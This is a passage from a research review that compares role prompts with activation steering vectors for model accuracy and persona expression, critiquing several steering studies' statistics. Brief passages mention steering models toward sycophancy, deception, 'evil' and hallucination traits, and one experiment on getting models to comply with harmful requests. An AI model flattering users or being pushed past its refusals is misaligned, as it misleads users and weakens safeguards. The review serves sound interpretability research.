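In triage, a role prompt will probably change how readily the model sends patients to hospital. None of these studies tested a cardiologist role on triage, but if it behaves like the emergency physician role, the model will send more patients with chest pain or palpitations to hospital. Whether that improves accuracy depends on how many of the patients are emergencies. Suppose the role raises accuracy by 20 points on emergencies and lowers it by 10 points on everything else. Where 70% of patients are emergencies, overall accuracy rises by 11 points (0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10). In a general clinic where 10% are, it falls by 7 points (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 10). The clinic might still accept lower accuracy, since a missed heart attack is far worse than an unnecessary trip to hospital, but it could also just tell the model to send doubtful cases to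 hospital.

The role should make the most visible difference in advice to a patient. If someone on warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee, a model prompted to act as a cardiologist is more likely to explain the risk of bleeding, suggest alternatives and say when to seek help. Xiao and colleagues found that roles did best on requests for advice, but made the answers somewhat less clear. The patient may also get a page of text after asking for three sentences, so the developer should check the length and wording of the replies as well as their medical accuracy.

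## Whether adding a role vector makes answers more accurate

Two studies from 2025 report that role vectors raise accuracy. Most of the gains are small, though, and some of the largest came on tests where the unsteered model did suspiciously badly. Neither study tried adding random vectors for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the role.

### Choosing the best of many vectors

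Potertì and colleagues tested their 29 roles on 2,457 MMLU questions from eight fields, including law, medicine and mathematics. As in Hu and colleagues' MMLU test, the researchers judged the seven models by the scores they assigned to the letters A to D, not by written answers.

The researchers used 70% of the questions in each role's field to choose that role's vector and tested it on the other 30%. They kept the test questions separate because the best of many vectors, like the best of many role prompts, may score well by luck. Suppose 100 vectors have no real effect, but each raises or lowers the number of correct answers by chance, typically by about three. The luckiest would probably gain seven or eight correct answers on the questions used to choose it, but its expected gain on new questions would be zero.

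Potertì and colleagues' results for Gemma 2 9B, the model they report most fully, don't seem to come from fresh questions alone. They label the maths test as 87 questions, and Gemma scored 29% without steering, or 25 correct answers. One more correct answer would be a 4% improvement on that score, yet their table includes improvements of 1.2% and 2.4%. Those figures fit the full set of 287 maths questions, where 29% is 84 correct answers and one more is a 1.2% improvement. The other seven fields show the same pattern.

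The figures therefore very probably cover the questions that the team used to choose the vectors, which would inflate a vector's gain in its own field. Its gains in other fields are more trustworthy, because the team did not choose it for its performance there.

### From percentages to questions

The gains are also smaller than they look, because the percentages are relative to the unsteered score. The mathematician vector's 9.5% in maths means a rise from 29.3% to 32.1%. If the figures do cover each full field, some of the results for Gemma 2 9B convert into questions as follows:

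| Vector | Field | Reported change | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | Maths | +9.5% | +8 of 287 |
| Nurse | Maths | +16.7% | +14 of 287 |
| Nurse | Medicine | +2.4% | +4 of 241 |
| Doctor | Medicine | +3.0% | +5 of 241 |
| Electrical engineer | Medicine | +5.9% | +10 of 241 |
| Lawyer | Law | +1.4% | +2 of 200 |
| Biologist | Natural science | +11.2% | +35 of 590 |
| Web developer | Computing and electrical engineering | −0.6% | −1 of 247 |

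The doctor vector's gain of five correct answers in medicine could be luck. How likely that is depends on how many answers changed, and Potertì and colleagues report only net changes. If the vector corrected five answers and made none wrong, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about one time in 16. If it corrected 20 and made 15 wrong, the figure would be about one time in two. The biologist vector's gain of 35 correct answers is harder to attribute to chance, but it came in the field for which the team chose that vector.

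### Help from the wrong profession

If role vectors supplied expertise, each should help most in its own field, and there is some sign of this. In all eight fields, the vectors from matching professions raised accuracy more on average than the rest, though in politics the difference was negligible. In maths, the three mathematical roles each added about six correct answers, and the other 26 each added about four. But the team chose each vector for its score in its own field, which would produce the same pattern even if the vectors supplied no expertise.

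The gains from individual vectors poorly matched the roles' expertise. The nurse vector helped maths far more than medicine. Of the 29 vectors, 26 raised the maths score, and the geneticist and economic researcher vectors raised it more than the mathematician vector did. In medicine, the electrical engineer and physicist vectors did better than all five medical ones. Similarly, in Llama 3.1 8B, the mathematician vector raised the medicine score by 7.1%, more than any medical vector did, but the maths score by only 3.3%.

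Potertì and colleagues acknowledge these gains across fields and suggest that role vectors may improve performance in general, perhaps by keeping the model on task. This is plausible because every vector contrasts specialised requests with the same general ones, so the vectors may share a component that represents specific questions rather than any profession. However, some vectors lowered performance outside their own field. In Qwen 7B, for example, the bailiff vector raised accuracy in law by 3.7% but lowered it in natural science by 14.5%.

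The team also checked whether the helpful vectors represented their roles. They asked the model what the symbol ♦ meant while adding a vector at three times the usual strength, and had Claude 3.5 Haiku judge whether the reply related to the role. In Gemma 2 9B, only 30% of the vectors that improved accuracy in the role's field produced a reply that Claude judged to be related. In the other six models, the figure was between 6% and 17%. The test may miss some vectors that do represent a role, but it provides no evidence that most of the helpful vectors do.

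### The politician and the maths test

Potertì and colleagues also ablated each vector, expecting accuracy to fall. It often did, but the pattern doesn't suggest that the vectors hold knowledge specific to a profession. Ablating the mathematician vector in Gemma lowered accuracy by 25% in maths, 21% in computing and electrical engineering, and 20% in law. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the dentist vector cut accuracy in medicine from 71% to about 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and lowered it in the other seven fields by 52–69%. Losing only knowledge of dentistry should not stop a model from answering questions about economics. The team removed the direction at every layer and every token, which probably damaged the model's ability to choose any multiple-choice answer.

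Surprisingly, ablating the politician vector raised Gemma's maths score by 46%, from 84 correct answers to 123. Ablating the sheriff, partisan and psychologist vectors raised it by 34–39%. No vector that the team added to Gemma raised the score nearly as much as ablating the politician vector did. The team's explanation is that ablation can remove noise while leaving useful information intact.

A simpler possibility is that Gemma's unsteered maths score understated its ability. Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, tested the same two models on 250 questions from five of MMLU's mathematical subjects. Gemma 2 9B averaged 45% and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 40%. In the tests by Potertì and colleagues, Llama scored a similar 43% but Gemma only 29%. The two studies used different samples of questions, so the comparison is rough. Still, Gemma could probably have answered about 40% of the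 maths questions, which is close to the 43% it answered with the politician direction removed.

A preference for one letter could cause such a shortfall. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger Gemma 2 27B had a 93% bias towards option A in a test with two options. If Gemma 2 9B has a milder form of this bias, a vector could raise its maths score just by weakening it. This could explain the nurse vector's success in maths without any reference to nursing. Potertì and colleagues could have checked this by shuffling the options and counting how often the model chose each letter.

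### A second medical exam

The best evidence from Potertì and colleagues comes from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions that played no part in choosing the vectors. Gemma 2 9B answered 52% correctly without steering. All five medical vectors improved on this:

| Vector | Accuracy on MedQA |
|---|---|
| None | 52.0% |
| Nurse | 53.6% |
| Dentist | 54.0% |
| Physician | 54.1% |
| Surgeon | 54.4% |
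| Doctor | 55.0% |

These gains are modest, at 1.6 to 3 percentage points, but the search for good vectors can't have inflated them in the same way. The vectors therefore probably help on medical multiple-choice questions.

It is unclear whether these vectors help because they are medical. The team tested only these five on MedQA, and the electrical engineer vector had scored higher than all of them on MMLU's medical questions. A dentist should also know much less general medicine than a physician, yet their vectors' scores differed by a tenth of a point. If the electrical engineer vector had also scored 55% on MedQA, the doctor vector's gain would not be evidence of medical expertise. Testing random vectors of the same size would have been an even more basic check.

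Potertì and colleagues did not test role prompts. They based their claim that role vectors affect accuracy more than role prompts do on a comparison with results from Zheng and colleagues, who mostly used other models. The comparison favours the vectors because each was the best of a large set, whereas most of Zheng and colleagues' results came from role prompts used as written. Role prompts also did better when Zheng and colleagues used the correct answers to choose them.

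### Steering and role prompts on the same questions

Wang and colleagues, who built their vectors from sparse autoencoder features, did test role prompts. They ran Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B on three question sets: GSM8K (school maths), SVAMP (arithmetic) and CSQA (common sense). In every prompt they asked the model to think step by step and gave it zero, one or four worked examples. They tested all 27 combinations of model, question set and number of examples, using the maths teacher role for GSM8K and SVAMP and the quiz contestant role for CSQA.

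Steering was more accurate than the question alone in 25 of the 27 combinations and equally accurate in the other two. The role prompts improved on the question alone in only 12, even though Wang and colleagues reported the best of the five versions of each prompt. Steering beat that best version in 17 of the 27 combinations and the average of the five versions in 19.

With no worked examples, the contest was much closer, and steering won only four of nine. The nine results are below, with the score for one worked example and no role alongside (accuracy in %):

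| Model and question set | No role | Best role prompt | Steered | No role, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 40.3 | 38.1 | 44.7 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SVAMP | 59.8 | 54.6 | 63.7 | 60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CSQA | 31.9 | 27.3 | 39.8 | 66.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GSM8K | 39.1 | 49.7 | 39.9 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SVAMP | 37.5 | 75.3 | 45.1 | 79.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, CSQA | 41.7 | 46.4 | 48.1 | 72.0 |
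| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 18.4 | 24.3 | 22.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SVAMP | 31.6 | 55.1 | 34.2 | 36.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, CSQA | 17.2 | 25.9 | 20.6 | 56.4 |

Wang and colleagues highlight two of these gains in their abstract, Llama's from 31.86% to 39.80% on CSQA and Gemma 2 9B's from 37.5% to 45.1% on SVAMP. On CSQA, steering beat the role prompt, which lowered Llama's score to 27.27%. On SVAMP, however, all five role prompts beat steering, raising Gemma's score to between 63.5% and 75.3%.

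### What one worked example repairs

Llama 3.1 8B scored only 32% on the common-sense questions, but it very likely knew more of the answers than that. Each question has five options, so guessing would give 20%. The score more than doubled to 66.75% when the prompt included one worked example, which asked what home entertainment equipment requires cable (the answer was a television). The example mainly shows how to reason briefly and state a letter after the word "Output", and it contains nothing that would help answer the other questions.

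The scoring method made the format of replies especially important. Wang and colleagues cut every reply off at 150 tokens. When the prompt contained no examples, they had GPT-4o extract the final answer without seeing the question, so that it couldn't solve the problem itself. But a model that ran past the limit before answering, or never named an option, would have scored zero even on a question it could answer. Gemma 2 2B scored 17.2% on CSQA, worse than guessing, which suggests that many of its replies contained no usable answer.

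Steering may therefore have helped the models finish an answer rather than find the right one. Some of the published examples show better reasoning. One problem asks how many packs of DVDs someone can buy with $93 if each pack costs $107 before a $106 discount. The unsteered model ignored the discount and answered 0.88, while the steered model correctly answered 93. But these examples were selected, so they can't show how much of the total gain came from better reasoning.

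If missing answers explain most of the gain, the gain should shrink once the prompt sets the answer format, and in Gemma 2 9B it did. With four worked examples in the prompt, steering raised accuracy by 0.22 points on GSM8K, 0.1 on SVAMP (one question in 1,000) and 0.66 on CSQA.

Llama's arithmetic is the main exception. With no examples in the prompt, steering raised Llama's scores on both GSM8K and SVAMP by about four points, whereas one worked example added only 2.4 and 0.5 points. Format problems are a less convincing explanation for these gains, and the role prompts lowered both scores. These two results are the study's best evidence that steering can do something a simple role prompt can't.

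### Settings chosen for each test

Even the Llama results depend on how the researchers chose their settings. Wang and colleagues list separate settings for each model, question set and number of examples, with steering strengths from 3 to 35. They used training questions to find the features, but they do not describe a separate set of questions for choosing the strength.

If the researchers chose the vector's strength using the test questions, winning or drawing all 27 comparisons is much less impressive. A strength close to zero leaves a model's answers almost unchanged, so someone who tries several strengths and keeps the best score will rarely score below the unmodified model. The role prompts had a similar advantage, because the reported score was the best of five, but a prompt has no strength setting that can be lowered until it does no harm.

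They didn't test random directions either, but they did replace the 15 best features with lower-ranked ones. Leaving out the top five turned Llama's gain of 7.9 points on CSQA into a loss of 1.2, which is good evidence that the choice of features mattered there. Gemma 2 9B kept most of its gains with lower-ranked features, which suggests that the effect depended less on which features were used. In both cases, they kept the settings that suited the best features, so the lower-ranked ones might have done better with other settings.

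### Pushing towards correct answers

Steering might also improve accuracy without a role. For each of MMLU's 57 subjects, Roh and colleagues made a vector by averaging a model's activations on questions it answered correctly and subtracting the average for those it got wrong. If steering can recover knowledge that a model fails to use, these vectors should be more likely to recover it than a vector for a role such as nurse or politician.

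Roh and colleagues then applied the vector to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, because some matter far more than others. Setting the most important of Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions to zero lowered accuracy in a subject by 14.6 points on average. In Qwen3 8B, the drop was 51.3 points. Testing each dimension in turn is slow, so they ranked the dimensions by the average size of their activations on questions from the subject. The top 100 included 89% of the ten dimensions that mattered most.

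They call these domain-critical dimensions. To steer, they used a mask m, a list of ones and zeros that keeps the chosen dimensions and discards the rest:

h′ = h + a·(m ⊙ v)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching numbers together. For example, if v is (3, 0, 4) and m is (0, 0, 1), steering adds only (0, 0, 4). Average changes in MMLU accuracy, in percentage points, were as follows:

| Model | Unsteered accuracy | Whole vector | Chosen dimensions only |
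|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 56.5% | +1.5 | +3.1 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 38.8% | +2.7 | +4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.6% | +1.6 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.3% | +1.5 | +2.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.6% | −0.1 | +1.4 |

These gains are probably too high as well. Each subject had only 50 test questions, so one question is worth two points, and the average gain for Gemma 2 2B is about one and a half questions per subject. Roh and colleagues tried ten strengths and five numbers of dimensions, and reported the best of the 50 combinations for each subject on those same test questions, so luck alone could produce a gain of that size. They tried the whole vector only ten times, once at each strength. When they used the same number of dimensions for every subject, the gain for Gemma 2 2B fell to between 1.5 and 2.1 points, compared with 1.5 for the whole vector.

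They compared their chosen dimensions with random ones in a separate experiment on getting a model to comply with harmful requests, where the chosen ones did much better, but they did not make that comparison for accuracy. The result for Gemma 2 9B is another reason for caution about role vectors. The nurse and biologist vectors seemed to work well in that model, yet a whole vector made from correct answers did not improve average accuracy, even at the best of ten strengths for each subject.

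### Disagreeing with a mistaken user

Answers also become less accurate when a model gives in to a user who is wrong. If a patient with a mechanical heart valve insists that apixaban is as safe as warfarin, the model should disagree. Kelkar and colleagues tested whether role vectors could reduce this kind of sycophancy. They compared ready-made vectors from a public library, for roles such as a skeptic and a judge, with a vector built for the purpose from about 2,000 labelled pairs of answers.

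Their test used 300 philosophical questions. Each stated the user's opinion and offered two answers, one of which agreed with the user, and appeared in both orders to cancel out any preference for a letter. The main measure was a score:

s = log P(agreeing answer) − log P(other answer)

Without steering, Qwen 3 32B had an average score of 3.00, which corresponds to the agreeing answer being about 20 times as likely as the other. The skeptic vector lowered the average by 1.82, to a level where it would be about three times as likely. On average, the skeptic, judge and devil's advocate vectors achieved 98% of the purpose-built vector's reduction in Qwen and 68% in Gemma 2 27B. In percentage points, the share of answers that agreed with the user changed as follows:

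| Vector | Gemma 2 27B (59.7% unsteered) | Qwen 3 32B (84% unsteered) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built | −8.9 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −9.6 | −18.1 |
| Devil's advocate | −8.7 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −9.3 | −4.4 |
| Average of ten random vectors | +3.0 | −1.6 |

Kelkar and colleagues' study has much better controls than the two studies on role vectors and accuracy. They chose each vector's strength on one half of the questions and tested it on the other half. They repeated this with several random splits, and 12–15% of the test questions in each split had helped to set the strength in another, so the tuning and test questions were not quite separate. They also tested ten random vectors at the same strength as the role vectors.

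In Gemma, the random vectors lowered the score by only 0.15 on average, and all three role vectors lowered it clearly more. In Qwen, the random vectors lowered it by 0.76 on average, but their effects varied widely, so the three role vectors were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond that average. Part of the role vectors' effect in Qwen, and of the purpose-built vector's, may therefore come from disturbing the model in almost any direction. If random vectors can change how often a model agrees with its user, they might also change how often it picks the right letter on MMLU.

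Philosophical questions of this kind have no agreed answers, so less agreement on them doesn't show more accuracy. To test accuracy, Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true claims and eight false ones. Qwen stated the correct fact in all 16 cases with the skeptic vector, with the judge vector and without steering, so the test could show a loss of accuracy but not a gain. With the devil's advocate vector, three replies were unclear. An AI model graded the replies without being blinded to which vector had produced each. Of the 144 saved replies, 99 had reached the 500-character storage limit.

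An earlier abstract of *Playing Devil's Advocate* claimed that role vectors, unlike the purpose-built one, preserved accuracy when the user was right. The revised study drops this claim because the original marking relied on keywords. With the purpose-built vector, for example, Qwen agreed that 2 + 2 = 4, but the marking program classed the reply as hedging. After regrading, the purpose-built vector also scored 16 out of 16, so the apparent difference in accuracy had come from the scoring rule.

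### What a fair test would hold equal

A fair comparison between a cardiologist prompt and a cardiologist vector would use the same model, questions and limit on reply length. To get a sound baseline before adding any role, the researchers should give the model a worked example or a clear instruction about format, shuffle the answer options, and check that its score is close to what others report for that model.

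Both methods also need an equal search. If the researchers try 100 vectors, they should try 100 versions of the prompt, choose the best of each on one set of questions, and fix every setting before they look at the test. They could then compare six conditions:

- **No role:** the question with the same format instructions as every other condition.
- **Neutral text:** a prompt as long as the role prompt that names no profession.
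- **Role prompt:** the best cardiologist prompt from the search.
- **Role vector:** the best cardiologist vector from the search.
- **Unrelated vector:** the best electrical engineer vector, after a search on the same medical questions.
- **Random vector:** the best of 100 random directions of the same size, after the same search.

The random vectors must go through the same search, because comparing the best of 100 role vectors with one random vector would give the role vectors 99 extra chances to score well by luck. If the electrical engineer vector does as well as the cardiologist vector, the benefit may be real but isn't specific to cardiology. If the best random vector also does as well, the benefit doesn't depend on using a role.

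The test would have to be much larger than most of those so far. A standard approximation for the number of questions is

n ≈ c × (2.8 / d)²

where c is the share of questions on which the vector turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, and d is the gain in accuracy. The figure 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. If a vector changes the result on 10% of questions and adds two percentage points, the researchers need about 2,000 questions (0.1 × 140²). MMLU's medical category in the study by Potertì and colleagues had 241.

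Finally, some of the questions should require a written answer that the researchers can check against a key. A vector that changes a model's preference for the letter A can raise its score when the model picks from a list of drugs, but is much less likely to help when the model has to name warfarin without a list.

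## Whether steering conveys a role as well as a prompt does

A role prompt conveys a role at least as well as an ordinary role vector, and usually better. Vectors come closest to matching prompts on broad traits such as extraversion, and do worst when an answer has to contain something specific. Researchers have closed much of the gap by training vectors to copy a prompt's effect on the activations, but they tested this on traits, topics and formatting rules, not occupations. Nearly all the scores in these studies come from models that graded how an answer reads, so they measure role expression, not accuracy.

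### Dispositions and knowledge

Bas and Novak (2025) argue in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* that steering changes a model's dispositions but can't supply the knowledge that an identity needs. They tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that encouraged it and five that encouraged its opposite or a neutral manner, and paired every prompt with 20 questions. They computed each steering vector as the difference between the two sets' average activations at layer 15 and added it at the same layer.

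The competing prompt was a single line that began "You are" and described the persona. GPT-4.1 graded how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. Average scores in four of the five categories were as follows:

| Category | Examples | Prompt | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion, neuroticism | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Misaligned behaviour | Deception, sycophancy | 69.4 | 71.3 |
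| Persona archetypes | Vegan, pirate, athlete | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 89.1 | 51.4 |

Results in the fifth category, writing habits, varied widely. Steering produced double spacing fairly well but often failed at capital letters. "Doctor", the closest of the 50 behaviours to a cardiologist, was among the worst, somewhere between 40 and 60 points behind prompting. Steered answers were also less relevant and coherent, averaging 44.0 and 49.3 out of 100, while prompted answers scored about 80 and 88.

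Bas and Novak's explanation is that a trait such as neuroticism affects how a model speaks, so adding one vector is enough to produce it. To answer as Marie Curie, the model also has to retrieve facts, such as her discovery of radium, and adding a vector doesn't retrieve them. If this explanation is right, a cardiologist vector might make a model sound cautious and clinical without making it mention kidney function.

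### Reasons to doubt the explanation

An experiment on steering strength in the same paper does not fit the explanation well. When Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20, persona archetypes reached some of the highest peak scores, above personality traits, but they scored below personality traits in the final comparison. The choice of strength may therefore explain the archetypes' low final score as much as missing knowledge does.

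The averages for relevance and coherence have a similar problem because they cover all trials. Both scores fell steadily as steering strength increased and were close to zero at the top of the range. If those trials include the strongest settings, a moderate strength would reduce relevance and coherence much less than the averages indicate.

Personality traits also suit the method better because, unlike occupations, they have opposites to subtract. Bas and Novak steered all 50 behaviours at the same layer, and they concede that searching several layers might help the categories that did badly.

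The gap for "Doctor" is particularly uncertain. It comes from charts that compare the steered model with two prompted ones. One is a GPT model, and the other is Llama 2 70B according to a caption but Llama 3.1 8B according to the text. Part of the gap may come from differences between the models.

Steering outperformed prompting most on behaviours such as making things up, where the gap was more than 60 points. Developers train chatbots to resist instructions to behave this way, and Panickssery and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 2. These results are weak evidence about whether steering conveys a role such as cardiologist as well as a prompt does, because a chatbot will play that role when asked.

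### Six occupations under five conditions

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues ran a more careful test, with occupations as the roles. The six roles were a mergers-and-acquisitions lawyer, a professor of corporate law, a general professor, an administrative assistant, a cashier and a competitive athlete. They used separate calibration questions to choose each steering strength, taking the most successful one that kept coherence above a set minimum. They collected 540 answers per condition, 90 to in-domain questions and 450 to out-of-domain ones.

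An answer succeeded if it fully expressed the role and stayed coherent. The success rates below are for the temperature at which steering worked best in each model (temperature sets how much randomness goes into the choice of tokens), in %:

| Condition | Qwen, in-domain | Qwen, out-of-domain | Qwen, all | Llama, in-domain | Llama, out-of-domain | Llama, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 18.9 | 7.3 | 9.3 | 22.2 | 4.9 | 7.8 |
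| Random vector | 28.9 | 8.2 | 11.7 | 20.0 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| Role vector | 55.6 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 37.8 | 10.2 | 14.8 |
| Role prompt | 80.0 | 25.6 | 34.6 | 83.3 | 25.1 | 34.8 |
| Prompt and vector | 80.0 | 34.9 | 42.4 | 78.9 | 35.1 | 42.4 |

On Qwen, the role vector raised the success rate from 9.3% to 32.0%. The random vector of the same size had no clear effect overall, so the gain depended on the vector's direction. The prompt's success rate was 2.6 points higher than the role vector's, but that difference could easily be chance.

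That tie depends on the mix of questions, five-sixths of which were outside the role's field. On questions within the field, the vector trailed the prompt by 24.4 points. If half the questions had been within the field, the prompt would have led by about 11 points overall. The within-field result is more relevant to the developer of a medical chatbot, since most questions to it are medical. The prompt also led overall at lower temperatures, by 8.5 and 10.9 points.

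The role prompts described how each role typically reasons, including in its own field, which a bare "You are a lawyer" would not do. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues suggest that these descriptions may explain the in-domain gap, but they did not test this. If the rubric rewards the same habits, the prompt also told the model much of what it would be graded on.

The vector raised Qwen's success rate more on in-domain questions (by 36.7 points) than on out-of-domain ones (by 20.0). This weakens the case for treating the in-domain gap as support for Bas and Novak's explanation, because a vector that conveys only manner should struggle on questions that take domain knowledge, such as a legal question answered as a lawyer. The vector plainly conveyed something of the role where knowledge matters most, though less than the prompt did.

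In a separate check, the grading model guessed which of the six roles each answer came from. On Qwen, it was right for 36.9% of steered answers and 37.8% of prompted ones, compared with 17.0% of answers given without a role, which is about chance. The check isn't fully independent, because the same model also did the grading and had access to all six rubrics. The role-specific effect ranged from 3.3 to 50.0 points across occupations, perhaps partly because all six vectors had to share one strength.

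### A model that barely responded

On Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised the success rate by 7.0 points at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely token, and had no measurable effect at the two higher temperatures. The prompt's success rate was about 20 points higher than steering's at all three temperatures.

Part of the prompt's lead came from answers that simply named the role. Llama did this in about a quarter of its prompted answers, with phrases such as "As a corporate M&A lawyer", and never when steered. On out-of-domain questions, the grader identified the role 31.6 points more often in prompted answers than in steered ones. Excluding the answers that named the role cut this lead to 10.3 points, so the prompt also conveyed the role in less obvious ways.

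To find out whether occupations were the problem, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues built a vector for answering in French and injected it in the same way. At the best strength, Qwen wrote clean, coherent French in 76.7% of answers. On Llama, the vector shifted the language but badly degraded the text, and no strength produced an acceptable answer. They revised the pass criterion after seeing some of the results, but Llama failed under every version.

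The French test bears on Bas and Novak's argument because they used the same Llama model. Answering in French requires no biographical or professional knowledge, yet one constant vector failed to make the model do it. A weak result for "Doctor" on this model therefore doesn't show that the knowledge the role requires was the obstacle. However, Bas and Novak got high scores for personality traits on the same model, so steering it with a vector can work. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues suspect that their setup was partly responsible for the French result, because they subtracted a default answer where others had subtracted an opposite one.

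### Broad traits and exact words

AxBench tests a much wider range of concepts, 500 for each model in the subsets below. Prompting won clearly on it at first. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, quote its original scores, which run from 0 to 2:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Vector from a difference of averages | 0.178 | 0.322 |
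| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the benchmark underestimated sparse autoencoders. The original study relied on existing labels for what each feature means and used the same strength for all features. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to topics using tagged posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, and tuned each feature's strength separately. Steering then came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, but still fell short of prompting. They also object that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair because developers train these models specifically to follow instructions. That is a reasonable objection to using the benchmark to draw conclusions about representations, but it doesn't matter to a developer who just wants the better method.

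SteerEval, a newer benchmark, helps to show where vectors fail. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, divided each target into three levels. For the personality trait of autonomy, the broad level is to express autonomy at all, the middle level is to express it by describing choices as one's own, and the narrow level is to use the exact term "self-authored". A grading model scored how well each answer expressed the target, followed the instruction and read as fluent text, and the harmonic mean of the three gives a score from 0 to 4. Llama 3.1 8B's averages on personality targets were as follows:

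| Method | Broad trait | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| Prompt | 2.46 | 3.14 | 3.36 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.25 | 3.55 | 3.44 |
| Vector from a difference of averages | 2.58 | 2.99 | 0.08 |
| Trained vector | 2.97 | 3.29 | 0.86 |

For broad traits and manner, steering vectors matched or beat a prompt with no examples but did worse than a prompt with three. The three-example prompt is arguably the fairer comparison, because each vector came from 70 example pairs. For exact wording, the simple vector had almost no effect. The trained vector did somewhat better, but its score of 2.12 on Gemma 2 9B was still well below the score for prompting.

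These results suggest that a constant vector seems to be good at making a whole class of words more likely but poor at producing a particular one. This is a better account than the contrast between dispositions and knowledge, because "self-authored" is not a fact the model has to look up, so missing knowledge can't explain why the vector fails to produce it. Portraying a pirate, a public figure or a doctor depends on particular words and details. Occupations probably fall somewhere in the middle, since no single term marks a cardiologist but general seriousness isn't enough either. Bas and Novak may be right that a plain vector is a bad way to play an expert, even if they are wrong about the reason.

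### A constant push and an uneven one

Heyman and Vandeputte measured how a prompt changes a model's activations at each token, which suggests a possible mechanism. They had a model write an answer under a prompt that encouraged sycophancy, then ran the same answer through the model with and without that prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Since the answer was identical in both runs, the difference at each token was the effect of the prompt.

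The effect was strong at some tokens and close to zero at many others. It tended to be strongest at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn towards or away from flattery.

A cardiologist prompt would plausibly also affect some tokens more than others. The role hardly matters halfway through the word "warfarin", but it does at the end of a sentence, where the answer could stop or go on to recommend blood tests. A constant steering vector pushes equally hard in both places. A vector strong enough to change what follows the sentence also disturbs the spelling of the drug's name, which may be why coherence falls as steering strength rises.

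Heyman and Vandeputte also measured how closely steering reproduces the effect of a prompt:

error = ‖Δprompt − Δvector‖ / ‖Δprompt‖

Each Δ is the change in a token's activations, and the vertical bars stand for length. An error of 0 means the vector changes the activations exactly as the prompt does, and an error of 1 is no better than adding no vector. When vectors were added at a single layer, the error rose above 1 at that layer, so the steered activations were further from the prompted ones than the unsteered activations were. The error fell below 1 in later layers, which apparently corrected some of the mismatch.

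### Vectors trained to copy a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte's remedy is to let the strength vary with the token:

h′ = h + a·λ(h)·z, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

Here z is the steering vector and a is the overall strength. Training sets z, w (a list of weights), and b (a single number). The values of w and b determine how strongly to apply z at each token.

For example, let z be (3, 0, 4), w be (0, 0.5, 0), b be −0.5 and a be 1. A token with activations (2, 1, 1) gives λ = 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 = 0, so nothing changes. A token with activations (2, 3, 1) gives λ = 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 = 1, so steering adds all of z and produces (5, 3, 5).

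They trained these numbers on answers the model had written under a prompt, adjusting the numbers until the steered activations resembled the prompted ones. For personality traits, they kept only answers that graders had rated as coherent and as showing the trait. Because this filter removes answers where the prompt failed, the vector could do better than the prompt.

The test used three traits: evil, sycophantic and hallucinating. Because stronger steering costs coherence, Heyman and Vandeputte compared all the methods at the level of coherence that prompting achieved. Average trait scores, out of 100, were:

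| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained varying vector, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained varying vectors, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

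When steering was applied at one layer, varying its strength improved scores by 9 to 25 points over a trained constant vector. Steering at every layer helped much more. Constant vectors at all layers beat the prompt on two of the three models, and varying the strength then added little or nothing. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers can redistribute the effect of a constant vector to the right tokens. Ordinary vectors therefore fall short only partly because a prompt's effect is uneven.

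On Llama 3.1 8B, subtracting averages at one layer scored 30.2, and training at every layer scored 96.4. All three traits are dispositions in Bas and Novak's sense, so the difference in method alone can account for a gap of more than 60 points. A better method might also make the "Doctor" vector work, but this is a guess until someone tests it on occupations.

On AxBench, the varying vectors at all layers scored higher than prompting, with 0.871 against 0.731 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.120 against 1.075 on the larger one, because they included the target concept more often. But their answers were less relevant to the question, which would make them worse for a patient who wants an answer and not just a doctor's tone. The drop was larger on the smaller model, where relevance fell from 1.76 to 1.43 out of 2.

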